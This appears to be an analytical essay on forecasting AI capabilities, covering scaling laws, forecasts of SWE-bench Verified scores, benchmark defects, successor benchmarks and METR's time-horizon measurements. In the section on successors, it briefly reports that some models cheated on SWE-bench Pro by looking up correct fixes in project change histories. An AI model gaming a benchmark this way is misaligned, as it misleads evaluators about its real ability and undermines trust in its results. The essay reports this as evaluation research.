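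These results are of limited use for forecasting, because the method predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. It is mainly useful for estimating an existing model's score on one test from its scores on others. The agent predictions were also tested on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and only GPT-4 for the other.

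Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than they look. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how accuracy is calculated from loss on twelve such benchmarks. They first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write. On the science test ARC Challenge, this had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

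Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the only alternative 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 7%. The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability but gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the usual scaling laws do not cover them. HumanEval does not list answer choices, so OpenAI had picked a test whose score was relatively easy to predict.

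In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped late, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use. The trend also depended on how the test was set up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices.

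The 39% may not apply to large models. Lourie and colleagues drew on two sets of experiments, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters. A task may show no trend because it is too hard for all the models in a study, or because the models are too similar. For example, Lourie and colleagues found a trend in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, once the models covered a wider range of loss. They also thought better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

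*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has since made some progress by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network, which learns how scores tend to develop from the training histories of public models. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped scaling law. Even the older method's small error doesn't contradict Lourie and colleagues, because a score that hardly changes is easy to predict, but predicting it doesn't help a forecaster. The network also needs a model's scores from earlier in training, whereas OpenAI made its loss forecast without partial results.

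The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that a model's loss predicts its ability well as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers control the training closely. OpenAI met this condition in 2023 by training its small models with the same method as GPT-4, but outsiders comparing different companies' models usually can't meet it.

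### Training after pretraining, and time to think

These laws all describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and they let models write out long chains of reasoning before replying. The laws don't account for either method, because their only inputs are pretraining computation, parameters and data.

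The HumanEval paper already showed how much extra computation at answering time can raise a score. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, the same model, with the same loss, produced at least one solution that passed the tests on 70.2% of them. A problem with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 39% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

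Such gains can themselves be predicted. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much two techniques would improve stronger models' performance on school mathematics problems: writing out the reasoning, and taking the most common of several answers. Both techniques are ways of using a finished model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and its effect depends on which problems the developer chooses and how long the training lasts.

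Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 show that loss can be a poor guide to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. The figures come from a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had since fallen below 0.8.

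Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress must have come from later training and reasoning. The change may look smaller than it was, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this.

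Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
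|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they score far higher than GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which came from more ambitious pretraining, has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. A forecast based on loss alone would have wrongly ranked it first.

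According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. He still thinks loss is the best guide to what pretraining contributes, because entirely new abilities tend to follow when it falls. But he also wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its computation, but it had no formula for predicting that recent models would become strong at cybersecurity and research mathematics.

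## One-year forecasts of the SWE-bench Verified score

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding ability partly because it knew how much computation it was using. Outsiders rarely know this about the leading models. Around the start of 2025, three groups forecast a coding score anyway, all on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects.

In February, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% by the start of 2026. The median answer in AI Digest's survey was 88% for the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* forecast 85% by mid-2025. The survey question resolved at 80.9%, and the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The three forecasts were too high by about 6, 7 and 10 points respectively, whereas most of the earlier contest forecasts had been too low.

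### How the scores rose

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened the tasks. Three developers checked each candidate, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem, such as a vague bug report or a test that would reject a correct fix. This removed 68% of the candidates. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

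GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks when SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024. The record was 55% when OpenAI announced in December that o3 had scored 71.7%. Progress then slowed. The best score was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% at the end of that year, and it reached 97% by September 2026.

Better models account for only part of the early rise. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. The best public setup known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Such setups often let the model retry and include instructions written for this benchmark, such as how to isolate the bug. A forecaster had to predict how much effort people would put into the setup as well as how good the models would be.

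### From release date to score

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in two steps. They first predicted the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups. To predict the ratings, the researchers fitted a straight line to the release dates and ratings of models that had set a new record when they came out.

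The second step converts a model's Elo rating, used as the measure of capability, into a benchmark score with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. Pimpale and colleagues fitted this curve to all the models they had scores for, because a given rating should correspond to about the same score whether or not the model was the best at the time.

As an invented example, suppose models rated 1,250 score 27% and models rated 1,300 score 50%. The curve then gives 73% at 1,350 and 88% at 1,400. If today's best model is rated 1,300 and the top rating rises by 100 points a year, the forecast for next year is 88%.

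A model's release date is a proxy for its computing budget and the quality of its training methods, which companies often keep secret. Using Elo as an intermediate step also lets the forecaster include ratings from models that nobody has tested on the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others by backtesting, or making forecasts from old data and checking them against later data. They divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that had set records.

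| Method | Typical error, starting from release date | Typical error, starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through a general-ability factor | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Ruan and colleagues had extracted the general-ability factor from many benchmark scores. It did slightly better than Elo, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because almost every leading model had a public rating. The backtest was a weak check on a one-year forecast of an agent's score, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and none of its six benchmarks involved agents.

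The real forecast for January 2026 was 54% based on 17 models run through a simple agent, and 87% with the best published scores added. The 54% was probably too low, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, passed 63 of 95 tasks (66%) in a representative sample run by Epoch AI, though Epoch AI's setup differed from the one used for the forecast.

The same method did worse on two other benchmarks. It predicted 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the best score was 82%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, it predicted 0.73 and the outcome was 1.13, although that forecast did not account for better setups. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, so something particular to SWE-bench Verified probably held its score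 down.

They also expected the record to pass 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. It did so in the first nine months of 2026, so this forecast was roughly right.

### The AI Digest survey

Most of the survey's 421 respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, and most of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI considers these views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. They are much less common elsewhere, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected.

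| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

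On RE-Bench, a score of 0 equals the performance of the code the model starts with, and a score of 1 equals that of a human expert. Two of the questions have two starting values because o3 appeared while the survey was open.

Fewer than half of the respondents gave 80% ranges. On average, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome across these six questions and one about public concern, close to the ideal of 80%. Respondents did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave median chances of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time.

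Respondents erred on Cybench because some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publicising a high score in hacking. For revenue, the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Many also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, their assumption gives at most about $19 billion.

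The accurate FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 appeared and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's creators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were predicting the score on a version of the test that did not yet exist.

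The seven-point error on SWE-bench Verified was large relative to the 28% of tasks that o3 had left unsolved. The forecast score of 88% would have cut that unsolved share by 58%, but the actual score cut it by about a third.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). The survey is therefore a poor guide to whose timeline is right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, because respondents were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put AI roughly on track for their median date of 2030, but the same argument would support the later dates equally well. People can also agree on next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil,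 who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree largely about how much can be inferred from a benchmark score about progress towards human-level AI.

AI Digest's second survey, for 2026, covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It closed on 25 January. Forecasts for that year could become outdated quickly. One forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* about a month after making hers.

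### AI 2027's forecast and how to count attempts

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% in a footnote about coding agents. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later graded the forecast using a starting score of 72% and a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. That rise was less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and the AI Futures Project called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow.

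*Checking in on AI-2027* argues that the forecast was remarkably close. It cites scores of about 80% for Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. To get those scores, Anthropic had each model make several attempts at each task and used another model to choose among them. The footnote doesn't specify whether this method is allowed.

The forecast also doesn't give a starting score. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* noted that the best published scores at the time were 62% to 65% with one attempt and about 70% with several. By August the record had risen by about ten points on either count, but the forecast required a rise of at least 15. The forecast was therefore too fast under both rules, missing by five points if several attempts are allowed and by ten if only one is. AI Digest apparently counted only single attempts, since it resolved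 its question at 80.9% three months after the 82% result.

### Why the score stopped near 80%

Respondents who expected a score of nearly 90% thought reasoning models would be particularly good at this kind of task, and they knew that companies were working hard to raise this score. Some also pointed out that benchmarks usually saturate soon after scores enter the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agreed with these reasons and was puzzled that the score was not closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, because its own review had put the error rate between 5% and 10%, and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested.

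Faulty tasks are a better explanation, given OpenAI's February 2026 audit. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes that differed from the original in some detail. For example, one task's tests fail unless the code has a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the bug report hadn't asked for. In one case, the original fix addressed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

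The defects in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks should have limited scores to about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which are worth about six percentage points. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the bug report did not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the developers of Django, the software being fixed, had added this setting around version 4.1.

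If the model that scored 80.9% got the same six points from defective tasks, it solved about 89% of the sound ones, very close to what the forecasters had predicted for the whole benchmark. The forecasters may therefore have predicted the models' ability accurately but misjudged the test. Their S-curves, like those of Pimpale and colleagues, rose towards a maximum of about 100%, and nobody knew in early 2025 how many tasks could be solved only by a lucky guess or by remembering the solution.

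Guessing or remembering must have become common by September 2026, because a system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks and so passes at least 67 of the 82 defective ones. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI gave its agent better tools and higher limits that February, which improved the models' results significantly, so its scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

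### Would the project accept the repair?

Even a sound test checks only whether the code works. A maintainer, who decides what goes into an open-source project, also cares whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference between passing the tests and meeting a maintainer's standards. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which their projects had once accepted.

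The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model whose repairs were accepted for 34% of the tasks would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, so by the adjusted scores, only a little over half of those passes would have counted with a maintainer.

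Some rejected repairs were only untidy, but others passed every test and still broke something else or failed to fix the bug. Newer models made fewer of these serious mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the earlier Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

METR's comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But METR helped the models by telling the maintainers not to require new tests, which a project would usually expect. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

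For a forecaster, it matters more whether the gap is growing. The models' scores with maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but this difference was only marginally significant. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. There is good evidence that test scores exaggerated how much finished work the agents of 2025 could produce, but only weak evidence that they exaggerated the rate of progress. METR thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in its early-2025 experiment.

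### The successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* in September 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some of the tasks would take a professional days. They kept most of the projects out of public view, including 18 that belong to companies. For the public tasks, they chose code with licences that discourage companies from using it in commercial products, hoping AI developers would leave it out of their training data. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts also wrote a list of requirements for each task, so that the model's instructions covered what the tests check.

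GPT-5 had the best initial score, 23.3%. Eight months later, the record on the public tasks was 80.3%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had taken about sixteen months to rise by less, from 33.2% to 80.9%. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports a score of about 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Much of that rise may be spurious. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks defective, and five software developers who reviewed the same cases separately counted 249. One task asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. If the developers were right, only 66% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the record score came from defective ones. Some of those points were easy to get because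 some defective tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

Some models had also cheated on SWE-bench Pro by looking up the correct fix in the project's change history, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark in June. When the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's combined index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

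The newest successor, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), is much harder than SWE-bench Verified. It has 100 tasks collected from practising engineers, covering 87 projects and 11 programming languages. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, while the original repairs in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 on average. Pigott checked that each task's grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged code, and kept 76 of the tasks private.

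In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 46.5%, and the weakest of the seven models scored about 32%. These figures include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of tasks solved. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its attempts. Pigott selected the tasks because current models found them difficult, so the first scores are low by design and are little help in forecasting how fast scores will rise.

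## METR's time horizon and the forecasts built on it

A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified is not equivalent to 60% on one of its successors, so every replacement benchmark starts a new trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody had built a test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge the best models of early 2025. In March 2025 METR put tasks from several sources on one scale, the time a skilled person takes to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains the method and uses it to forecast when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month.

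An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task rather than a thousand-hour one, because many people could share the work.

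### Timing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, all scored by computer. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. In one, the agent fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes); in another, it writes a program to convert data between two formats after working out the conversion from examples (56 minutes). The other seven are the eight-hour machine-learning problems of RE-Bench.

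METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no human timings.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts as an equal step.

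Leaving out the failures probably has a larger effect. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Someone who gave up after six hours on a task that would have taken ten doesn't affect the average, so the recorded times for the hardest tasks may be too short. But METR thinks its times are too long, because its contractors started each task with no background and an employee who already knew the project would be faster. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

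### From successes to a horizon

Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a sliding score, they set the pass mark at a human level of performance. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

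For an invented agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. For this agent, it is 12 minutes. In the paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The difference is larger when the curve is flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. A forecast of "the time horizon" is therefore incomplete without the percentage.

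Many employers would care more about the time horizon at 99% reliability, but METR doesn't estimate it. Doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows by the same factor over equal periods. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025.

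To find out what had improved, the researchers read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of its failures but only 2 of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones lengthens every model's horizon. If this doubles every horizon, the line shifts up but its slope stays the same.

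The forecast extends this line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. One reason for choosing a month is that new employees begin to be useful after roughly that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. The first version of the paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of about 50 minutes. Reaching 167 hours requires a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, these would take nearly four and a half years, until the summer of 2029, which is consistent with the paper's central estimate of mid-2029.

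The forecast's 80% interval begins in mid-2028, but the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one passage and mid-2031 in another. Kwa and colleagues also found that o3 was well above the trend line (p = 0.006), which suggested that growth had sped up. They wrote that if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, AI would probably reach a one-month time horizon in 2027, or possibly in late 2026. They had little confidence in this faster projection because it was based on only seven models.

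### The forecast and November 2026

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The original seven-month trend predicted three doublings between February 2025 and November 2026, which would have raised the time horizon from 50 minutes to 6.7 hours. That was too low by a factor of four. Doubling every four months would have produced 5.25 doublings and a time horizon of about 32 hours, about a fifth too high. On the seven-month trend, AI would not have reached 27 hours until January 2028.

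The forecast was off even allowing for the paper's confidence interval. Starting from a time horizon of 50 minutes, the doubling times at the ends of the interval, 240 and 166 days, give about 5 and 12 hours. The interval covered noise from the choice of tasks and from the AI's attempts at them, but not a change in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from a possible change in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work.

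A forecaster in March 2025 had to choose between six years of data and a recent speed-up seen in a handful of models. The speed-up turned out to be the better guide. Todd faced a similar choice, and his forecasts were also too low because he assumed a pace between the old and new ones. These cases suggest giving a much wider range when the long and short trends disagree, though they don't prove that forecasters should always follow the most recent data.

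The paper's forecast for month-long tasks now looks too late. The time horizon would have to double about 2.6 more times to grow from 27 hours to 167, or about a month of work. At the current pace, it would get there in September 2027. Even if growth slowed to one doubling every seven months, it would reach 167 hours around June 2028, at the early end of the paper's range.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's newer forecasts may also prove too low. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of about 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, the November figure implies an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours.

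### How new tasks changed the old horizons

These comparisons treat an hour on the new tasks as equal to an hour on the old ones, but an earlier revision shows how much the tasks can affect the result. At the beginning of 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then re-estimated the horizons of some existing models on the new set of 228 tasks.

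| Model | Original 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. But the estimate for the older model fell and those for the newer ones rose, which makes the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR had also changed the software that runs the agents, but that made less difference. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes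 with the old software and 270 with the new.

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. Errors in these estimates are a more serious weakness than an error that affects every task, because the newest models' horizons depend mainly on the long tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, Opus 4.5's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but GPT-4's would be unaffected. Correcting that error would lengthen the doubling time between the two models, based on the figures in the table, from about five months to nearly six.

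*METR time horizons now 10x year* used the revision to estimate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the prediction runs through 2027.

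### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took its contractors eight hours or less. By February 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of these tasks. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because there are too few hard tasks. Failures show where an agent's success rate begins to fall. If an agent solves nearly everything, curves with very different horizons fit its results about equally well, and one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. Going from 5 hours to 66 takes 3.7 doublings, which is more than two years of progress at the original pace and over a year at the pace METR reported in November.

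In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model at roughly 16 hours, the upper end of the range METR could measure reliably.

Longer tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Those hours exceed the human time METR used for all 170 of its original tasks. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the first study, METR would need about 6,400 hours to time the same number of successful attempts.

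The tasks in the November update are longer and harder, and comparing the May and November results shows that they don't simply extend the old set. Going from 16 hours to 27 in a little over six months implies a doubling time of more than eight months, less than half the pace METR reported. This may partly reflect a difference in how the two models were released, since the November figure covers only public ones, and the 16-hour figure could be wrong by a large factor. But the new tasks may also be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time. If so, the November figure understates AI progress since February 2025, and the original forecast was too low by more than the factor of four.

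### Cotra's two guesses

In January 2026, along with her ten predictions about tasks, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. The record was just under five hours when she made the forecast, so she expected it to double about every five months.

The next month, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, one doubling short of her forecast with ten months to go. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also pointed out that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a giant game to a new system. These jobs would take people weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than most people had expected. The jobs are unusually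 easy to check, though, and AI can manage much longer tasks when that is the case.

The November figure favours her January guess. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in late November becomes about 35 by the end of December, which is about half a doubling above 24 hours and one and a half doublings below 100. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a similar estimate by Todd, who used Anthropic's capability index to calculate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

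The later guess is still defensible. Cotra was guessing what AI would achieve on tasks like METR's existing ones, and she doubted that METR could make enough of them to find out. If the horizon on the old tasks was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of the year, much closer to 100 than to 24. But the 12-hour estimate may have been too high. If the horizon started at 5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the same growth would bring it to 34 hours.

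Her guess of over 100 hours required a doubling time of just over three months, close to the pace METR later reported. She seems to have been nearly right about how fast horizons were growing but may have started from too high a number. A forecaster who had averaged the last few models, or used the fitted line instead of the newest data point, would have revised their forecast less in March.

### Unrealistic tasks

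METR's chart became popular with people who wanted to know when AI would replace office workers, and many critics object to that use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure "tells us almost nothing" about when that will happen. His first complaint is that the tasks are artificial, which METR acknowledges. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake.

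Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the situation changed while the agent was working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If the same is true of real work, AI will reach a given horizon on real work later than on METR's tasks, but the delay will stay fixed.

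This is only moderately reassuring, because even METR's messier tasks were self-contained and scored automatically, so the test covers a narrow range of messiness. Naam argues that the gap widens on real work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, horizons 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than that trend between June and October.

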